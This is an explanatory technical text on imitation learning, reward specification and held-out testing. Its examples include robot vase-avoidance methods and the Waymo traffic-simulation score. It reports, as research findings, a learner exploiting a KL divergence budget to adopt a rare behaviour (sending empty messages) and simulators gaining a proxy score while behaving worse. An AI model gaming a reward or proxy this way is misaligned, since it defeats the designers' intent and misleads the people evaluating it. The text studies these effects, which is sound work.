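With a divergence budget of 10 nats, the agent also sent empty messages, but less consistently. That budget lets an agent always do something that the original model does once in about 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. GPT-3.5, another language model, chose the original model's chats over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer chats, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the divergence per token was lower. Designers should therefore look at the total divergence over a run, not the average per step.

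The experiment shows that a learner can turn a small allowance into a permanent change of behaviour. However, the failure it produced, a condescending silence, is mild, and the theory is about an imitator that nobody can build. The full argument also needs reward-maximising behaviour to be usually simple, which the experiment doesn't show. A chi-squared penalty would probably make such a permanent change harder. If a learner always does something that the reference policy does once in 22,000 runs, KL is 10 but χ² is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues didn't test this penalty, and it can't stop the learner from copying mistakes that the clone makes often.

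One proposal is a more cautious imitator that keeps every plausible model of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if three models assign probabilities of 0, 2% and 5% to the expert pushing past the vase, and 100%, 98% and 95% to the expert walking round it, the cautious imitator never pushes past, walks round 95% of the time, and asks a person for help the remaining 5%. If the true model of the expert is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the expert. The requests for help become rare over time, but in 2024 nobody knew how to build a practical version.

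### Asking people for the missing feature

The designer can also bring the missing variable into the matching space. Haug and colleagues turned teaching risk into an algorithm for this, called TRGREEDY. It works in rounds:

1. The teacher has a fixed list of features that it could reveal, for example by adding a sensor to the robot.
2. For each one, the teacher calculates what the teaching risk would be if the learner had it, and reveals the feature that lowers the risk most.
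3. The learner trains again to match the demonstrations with its longer list, and the next round begins.

The list has to be fixed because a teacher who could reveal anything would reveal the true reward, which would bring the risk to zero in one step.

In a test on a grid with 25 regions, a few of which had high rewards or obstacles that carried penalties, TRGREEDY usually chose one of those few first. In larger grids with 100 true features, 70 of which the teacher could reveal, it did much better than adding features at random. A rival method trained a learner with each candidate feature and kept the best feature, which worked slightly better but took far longer. That method also requires the teacher to know how the learner trains, whereas with TRGREEDY the teacher only needs to know the true reward and which features the learner lacks. Designers rarely know the true reward, but they could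 run the algorithm with several plausible sets of weights and check whether the vase ranks near the top each time.

TRGREEDY can propose only features on the teacher's list. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets an ordinary user add a missing one. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop, and a worried person pushes the arm away. If one of the robot's existing features can explain the push, such as distance from the table, the robot adjusts that feature's weight. If none can, it infers that a feature is missing and prompts the person for help.

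The person then gives the robot feature traces. To teach "close to the laptop", they place the arm above the laptop and move it outwards until the distance feels safe. They do this several times in different directions. Every earlier position on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in the study, provides 741 comparisons. Ten such traces give 7,410, which is enough to train a small neural network that computes the new feature. The robot then uses the original push to set the feature's weight.

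On a real arm with seven joints, ten traces were enough to learn most of the six features the researchers tried. They compared this method with a network trained to infer the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward for every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained more positions. This is probably because good demonstrations stay away from the laptop and so provide little information about how bad it is to be near it, while traces start right above it.

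Twelve people new to the method also taught three features each in a simulator. Their features were somewhat worse than the researchers' own but still led to better rewards than expert demonstrations on the real arm did. All twelve had a technical background, though, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Training on the robot's measured positions and rotations together worked poorly because some of them happened to vary together in the traces, so the researchers chose one or the other by hand for each feature.

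*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to learning from demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates how to combine them. This fits imitation better because the designer could add the new features to the matching space before training, but only if the demonstrations record where the laptop was. If they don't, the designer can still use the feature in a penalty.

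Bobu and colleagues expect people to find it awkward to teach features that change abruptly. To teach "the vase is broken," for example, a person would have to break a vase for every trace. "Close to the vase" is much easier to teach. The method also depends on someone noticing the danger and stepping in, which is hard to rely on if the robot works alone or if its first mistake does serious harm.

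### What an intact vase reveals

The way people keep a room often shows what they care about. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that someone who walks through a room every day without breaking the vase in the middle has probably been avoiding it. A robot that finds the vase intact can infer this without any demonstrations.

Suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase would break it on half of their walks through the room, and someone who cares would break it on 2% of them. After one walk, an intact vase is about twice as likely if the person cares. After five walks, it is 29 times as likely (90% versus 3%). The actual method does this for every feature at once. For each possible set of preferences, it adds up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that would have left the room as the robot finds it, then picks the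 preferences with the highest total. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer specified.

The researchers compared this with two general penalties, one for any change to the room's features and one for making parts of the environment's future unreachable. All the tests took place in small grid worlds:

| Situation | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inference from the room |
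|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's shortest path | fails | works | works | works |
| Toy train that moves by itself | fails | fails | works | works |
| Train that needs a new battery | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Vase far from the person's usual path | fails | works | works | fails |

With the penalty for change, the robot immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery test, the specified reward didn't include the train. Both general penalties counted using up a battery as damage, so the robot let the train stop. The inference method used the missing battery and the running train to infer that the person wanted the train to run.

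The last row shows the method's main weakness. If the person never had a reason to go near the vase, they would have left it intact whether or not they cared about it, so its condition is no evidence of whether they did. A robot with a different destination then walked straight through the vase. The problem disappeared when the method treated the person's starting point as unknown, because the vase would have been in the way from some of the possible starting points. Assuming too short a period of past activity also weakened the results, though too long a period did little harm to inferences about what to avoid.

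The method needs a feature that represents whether the vase is broken. Shah and colleagues supplied a count of broken vases, so the method only had to find its weight. Without that count, the robot could not distinguish a room with an intact vase from one with a broken vase. The method also needs a model of how the environment works to infer whether keeping the vase intact took any care. Shah and colleagues described both assumptions as unrealistic and suggested that later work might relax them.

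*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) relaxed these requirements by learning the features and a model that runs the environment backwards. On simulated robots, it recovered fairly good task rewards from a few observed states and sometimes imitated a skill from a single state. As with image features, though, a designer can't assume that the learned features represent a broken vase.

### What the designer must already know

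| Option | What the designer needs | What the designer can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | The idea that vases can break, a way to measure it, and a price | An example of careful behaviour |
| Reference policy | A policy that is careful with vases, and a limit on how far the learner may depart from it | The idea that vases matter |
| TRGREEDY | A list of features that includes the vase, and the true reward | Knowledge of how the learner trains |
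| Feature traces | A person who notices the danger, and measurements that include the vase's position | The idea that vases matter, until someone objects |
| Inference from the room | A feature for broken vases, a model of the environment, and people who had to avoid the vase | A price for the vase |

When the designer can name and measure a problem, a penalty is the simplest option, and the other experiments give no reason to replace it. The designer has to guess the penalty's weight, though, and inference from the room could in principle supply a better one. Feature traces could supply the feature that this inference needs. None of the studies above tested such a combination.

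Only the reference policy and the person watching can help with problems the designer hasn't thought of, and a reference policy cloned from demonstrations may have learned nothing about vases. An older controller with a long record of safe use in similar rooms is a better reference, even if it is slow or clumsy, because the learner only needs to copy its caution. The simulator must contain breakable things for this to work. If it has no vases, the reference policy has nothing to avoid, and the learner can stay close to it without learning to avoid vases.

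## Testing on variables that were not matched: traffic simulation

After adding a penalty or a careful reference policy, the designer still has to find out whether the robot breaks vases. One way is to keep some outcomes out of training and measure them separately, in four steps:

1. Before training, list the outcomes that people care about. For the robot with the cup, these might be broken vases, spills, scratched furniture and how often someone has to jump out of the way.
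2. Keep some of them out of the matching space, out of the rewards and penalties, and out of any decision about which version of the robot to keep. It would be reckless to leave a serious known danger out of training just to have something to test, but a related outcome can take its place. If training penalises broken vases, the test can count books knocked off shelves.
3. Measure these held-out outcomes for the learner and the expert in the same rooms. The expert isn't perfect either, so a rate above zero doesn't by itself mean that the learner is worse.
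4. Repeat the measurements as training continues. If the match keeps improving while a held-out outcome gets worse, further training is probably doing harm.

Rare failures take many runs to measure. If the learner breaks the vase in 40% of runs and the expert in 1%, a couple of dozen runs of each will usually reveal the difference. Reliably distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 runs of each. A run of 300 trials without a broken vase is still compatible with a 1% failure rate.

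Traffic simulation is a useful case because the field's standard measure scores how closely distributions match on a published list of features. Researchers have trained on that measure, criticised it and compared it with outcomes it leaves out.

### Earlier tests of simulated drivers

Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic. They can replay recordings of real traffic, but the recorded cars don't react when the self-driving car does something that wasn't in the recording. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) points out that replayed cars therefore seem far too aggressive, while simulated drivers that follow simple rules are too accommodating. Many researchers instead train simulated drivers to imitate recorded ones.

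Some earlier work used adversarial imitation. In *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior Using Multi-Agent Reward Augmented Imitation Learning* (2019), Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues let the learned policy control every car in a scene and added penalties for behaviour a designer already knows is bad, such as collisions and leaving the road. They then examined emergent properties, which arise when many cars interact and may look wrong even if each driver seems realistic alone. However, once training penalises collisions, the number of collisions only shows whether the penalty worked.

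Researchers had not agreed on how to test traffic simulations. Of the 13 earlier evaluation methods that Montali and colleagues list, ten measured collisions, five measured how often cars left the road, and six compared distributions with recorded data. The collision rate alone is a poor test of realism, because it can be zero when the cars never move.

### How the Waymo score works

In 2023 the self-driving company Waymo started a public contest with a common score. It works like this:

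1. The simulator receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic. It then generates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second.
2. For each road user and each feature, such as speed, the evaluation pools the values from all steps of all 32 futures and sorts them into a histogram.
3. It looks up how common the recorded value at each step is in that histogram. If 30% of the simulated speeds fall in the same bin as the recorded one, that step gets 0.3.
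4. It combines the steps by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back, then takes a weighted average over the features.

Of the nine features in 2023, four described motion (speed, acceleration, angular speed and angular acceleration). Three described interaction (distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and whether a collision happened), and two related to the map (distance to the edge of the road, and whether the road user left the road).

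If p is the recorded distribution over the bins and q the simulated one, the score for one road user and one feature such as speed is

e^(−H(p)) × e^(−KL(p‖q))

where H(p) is the entropy of the recording. The simulator can only change the second factor, so it gets the highest score by matching the recorded distribution. The first factor explains why even a perfect match usually scores below 1. If a car spends half its time in one speed bin and half in another, the best possible score for speed is 0.5. Montali and colleagues entered the recorded futures themselves, copied 32 times, and got 0.722. The best real entry in 2023 got 0.645.

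### What the score leaves out

Each feature has its own histogram, so the score mostly misses relations between features, such as slowing down near other road users. Time to collision partly makes up for this because it depends on both speed and distance. Pooling the time steps also discards their order. Montali and colleagues pooled them so that a simulated driver doesn't have to act at exactly the same moments as the recorded one.

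The score counts collisions only once per future. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the effect of this by using 32 copies of the recorded traffic as the futures and adding artificial collisions. One collision in every copy lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, but a collision at every step of a single copy barely changed it.

Waymo has revised the score twice. According to its *Sim Agents* page, the 2024 revision smoothed the estimates of speed and acceleration to make them more precise, and switched from boxes to capsules for detecting collisions because capsules are closer to the shapes of real road users. It also improved off-road detection near overpasses and recalibrated the histogram bins. In 2025, Waymo added a tenth feature, whether a vehicle runs a red light, and restricted time to collision to vehicles. Waymo gives no reason for either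 2025 change, but the first makes sense because a simulated car that ran a red light had previously lost points only if this also affected another feature, for instance by causing a collision.

The recordings cause a different problem. In 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, Cornelisse found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded trajectories and a departure from the road in 16.3%, and attributed these mainly to labelling errors. A simulator loses points if it doesn't reproduce them. To measure the effect, Cornelisse scored copies of the recordings that were exact except that every collision and off-road event was deleted. They got 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also notes that models with more collisions can score higher because they fit the flawed recordings better.

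But a simulator without any collisions isn't ideal either. Montali and colleagues point out that some drivers are distracted, and that removing every collision removes the rare events that a self-driving car has to cope with. Testing a car requires simulated drivers who make mistakes about as often as people do, even though the car's developers want the car itself to make none.

### Training on the score

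Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026) used the score as a reward in *RLFTSim*. They started with SMART, a model that predicts each road user's next half-second of movement, much as a language model predicts the next token.

The score rates a whole set of futures, but reinforcement learning needs to know which of them helped. The researchers therefore remove one future at a time and calculate the score of the rest:

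reward for a future = average of all these scores − score without that future

Suppose there are four futures, and leaving out each in turn gives scores of 0.76, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.78, which average 0.77. The first future gets a reward of 0.01, because the set is worse without it, and the last gets −0.01. A future can get a reward by including plausible behaviour that the others lack. Scoring each future alone would lose this advantage and make the rewards much noisier. As with the reference policies described earlier, a KL penalty kept the model close to its original version.

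The researchers compared this reward with simpler ones. The distances in the table are between simulated and recorded positions, first averaged over all 32 futures and then for the closest one:

| Rewarded for | Waymo score | Collisions | Off-road | Average distance | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original SMART) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 2.59 m | 1.30 m |
| Waymo score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 2.55 m | 1.31 m |
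| Avoiding collisions, staying on the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 2.62 m | 1.36 m |
| The same, plus staying close to the recording | 0.7788 | 4.93% | 14.73% | 2.39 m | 1.32 m |

In the official test, training raised the score from 0.7824 to 0.7867, the highest of the models compared. The recorded futures score 0.8293, so this gain closed about 9% of the gap between the model and the recordings.

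Collisions and off-road driving became less common, but both are features of the score, so this doesn't show what happened outside it. The two distances aren't part of the score. The average distance improved slightly and the closest got slightly worse, which would fit futures that vary a little less than before. Neither distance is a good measure of what people care about, since a driver can reasonably act differently from the recorded one.

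The model showed no sign of the runaway exploitation seen with frozen discriminators. However, the score peaked after half a pass through the training data and had fallen slightly after one and a half. The KL penalty also limited how much the model could change. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score a proxy for realism and suggest that its flaws may partly explain why it levelled off. A stronger test would have tracked outcomes outside the score, such as cars stopping for no reason.

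### Fewer violations, lower score

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) traces such stops to a variable missing from the demonstrations. The recordings come from a single car's sensors. If another driver brakes for an obstacle that those sensors can't detect, the recording contains the braking but not the reason for it, and a simulator that imitates the recording may learn to brake on an empty road.

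Their method, CRAFT, uses an existing simulator to generate 32 futures for each of 15,000 scenes. Automatic rules label six kinds of failure, including collisions, traffic-light violations and unexplained stops. A second network learns to recognise these failures and, during simulation, lowers the probability of movements that lead to them. The researchers counted violations by all moving road users. CAT-K in the table is SMART after further training on its own simulated traffic.

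| Traffic | Waymo score | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with off-road driving | Scenes with a traffic-light violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | – | 5.2% | 14.4% | 20.7% |
| SMART | 0.7630 | 15.1% | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 0.7647 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 36.5% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 0.7190 | 11.9% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.7189 | 10.8% | 16.6% | 26.6% |

The two versions with CRAFT have the lowest Waymo scores but the fewest violations of every kind, so ranking by violations reverses the official ranking. The expert also needs testing, because a violation rate of 26% would look terrible without a baseline. The recorded traffic in the first row has a rate of 20.7%, partly because the count includes cars that fail to move at a green light.

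Wang and colleagues argue that the Waymo score rewards similarity to incomplete recordings. In one scene, a recorded car slows down and then disappears from the data after about four seconds. The car simulated by CAT-K keeps slowing until it stops in the middle of an empty road, and scores 0.61, while the one simulated by CRAFT drives on and scores 0.51.

The scene illustrates their point well, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. With CAT-K alone, the closest of the 32 futures is on average 1.99 metres from the recording, and the average over all 32 is 3.88 metres. With CRAFT added, the figures are 3.34 and 3.55. The closest future is then hardly closer than the average one, so the 32 futures are probably almost the same. The Waymo score rewards variety, and Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied futures from one model scored 11% higher than 32 copies of its most likely future.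 A simulator that always produces the same traffic is less useful for testing a car, so part of CRAFT's lower score seems to reflect a real loss that violation counts don't measure.

The violation counts are also a weaker test of CRAFT than of the other simulators, because CRAFT learned from labels for the same kinds of violation. The evaluation used about 880 scenes, 2% of the validation set, which is enough to show that CRAFT reduced collisions but not to tell which of SMART and CAT-K has fewer.

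*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) found a similar disagreement with a different method. SMART scored 0.755 and drivers that learned mostly by practising with copies of themselves scored 0.725, but SMART collided more often and completed its task less often.

### Scoring more of the road users

A test can also miss failures because it covers too few road users. A scene in Waymo's data contains up to 128, but as Ahmadi and colleagues explain, the score covers only the car that made the recording and up to eight others. Those others don't always include the road users most relevant to that car.

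In *Beyond Simulation*, Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2025) added every road user whose presence affects what the recording car does, using labels from an earlier dataset. They also changed the test to compare two setups. In the first, the simulator controlled everyone, as in the contest. In the second, the recording car followed its real path while the simulator controlled the rest. This is closer to how a developer would use the simulator, since the car under test makes its own decisions. If a scene's score was more than 0.05 lower in the second setup, either with or without the recording car's own score, they counted the simulator as confused.

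In one scene, the car that recorded the data stopped when the light turned yellow. The simulator TrafficBots V1.5 instead has this car drive through the intersection without slowing. When the researchers replayed the real stop, the simulated car behind failed to react and ran into it. A self-driving car trained in this simulator could learn that stopping at traffic lights is dangerous.

TrafficBots V1.5 failed in 16.7% of scenes with the official selection of road users, and in 24.8% after the researchers added the road users that affect the recording car. The features were the same in both tests, so the extra failures came from behaviour that the official selection had left out.

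The test also changed the order of the simulators, even with only the usual road users:

| Simulator | Waymo score | Scenes where it was confused |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scores higher than TrafficBots V1.5 but was confused about twice as often. Schofield and colleagues attribute both models' confusion to training in scenes where they controlled everyone, so they could rely on the other cars to cooperate. SMART trained on recorded movements, which don't adapt to it. SMART's low rate of confusion also suggests that the 0.05 threshold isn't mainly picking up random differences between sets of futures.

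The researchers then retrained TrafficBots V1.5 with a random 10% of road users following their recorded paths. Its confusion rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, but its Waymo score also fell, from 0.662 to 0.655, so a developer choosing by score alone would have kept the original version, which was worse for this purpose.

### The limits of held-out variables

Testing on held-out variables only catches failures that someone thought to measure. The Waymo score had no feature for red lights until 2025 and still has none for stopping on an empty road. A good result on one held-out variable is weak evidence about the others unless something physical connects them. For example, a robot that never knocks over books may still spill the cup. It therefore helps to have people watch some runs without a checklist, and to add a measurement for anything that looks wrong to them.

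A test on held-out scenes can still measure the same variables a model was trained to match. Waymo keeps the futures of its test scenes secret and limits each team to three submissions in 30 days, which makes it hard to fit a model to those scenes. But the features are public, and anyone can train on them using other scenes, as Ahmadi and colleagues did. New scenes can show whether a simulator matches speeds in general, but not whether it gets anything right that the features leave out.

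A variable also stops being held out when the designer uses it to choose between versions, even if it never enters a reward. Suppose a designer trains 20 versions of the robot, each with a true vase-breaking rate of 5%, and tests each one 100 times. There is about an even chance that at least one version will break the vase no more than once. If the designer picks that version and reports its result, the robot will seem at least five times safer than it is.

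Testing the chosen version again on new runs corrects for this kind of luck, but not for the other effect of selection, which is to favour versions that do well on the measured outcome at the expense of something else. For example, the robot that breaks the fewest vases may be the one that most often gives up and leaves the cup in the kitchen.

A designer who finds a serious failure should still fix it, even though the variable that revealed it can then no longer serve as an independent test. The list from the first step therefore needs some outcomes that nobody measures until the robot is otherwise finished. If the robot fails on one of these and the designer retrains it, the next final test needs a different outcome.
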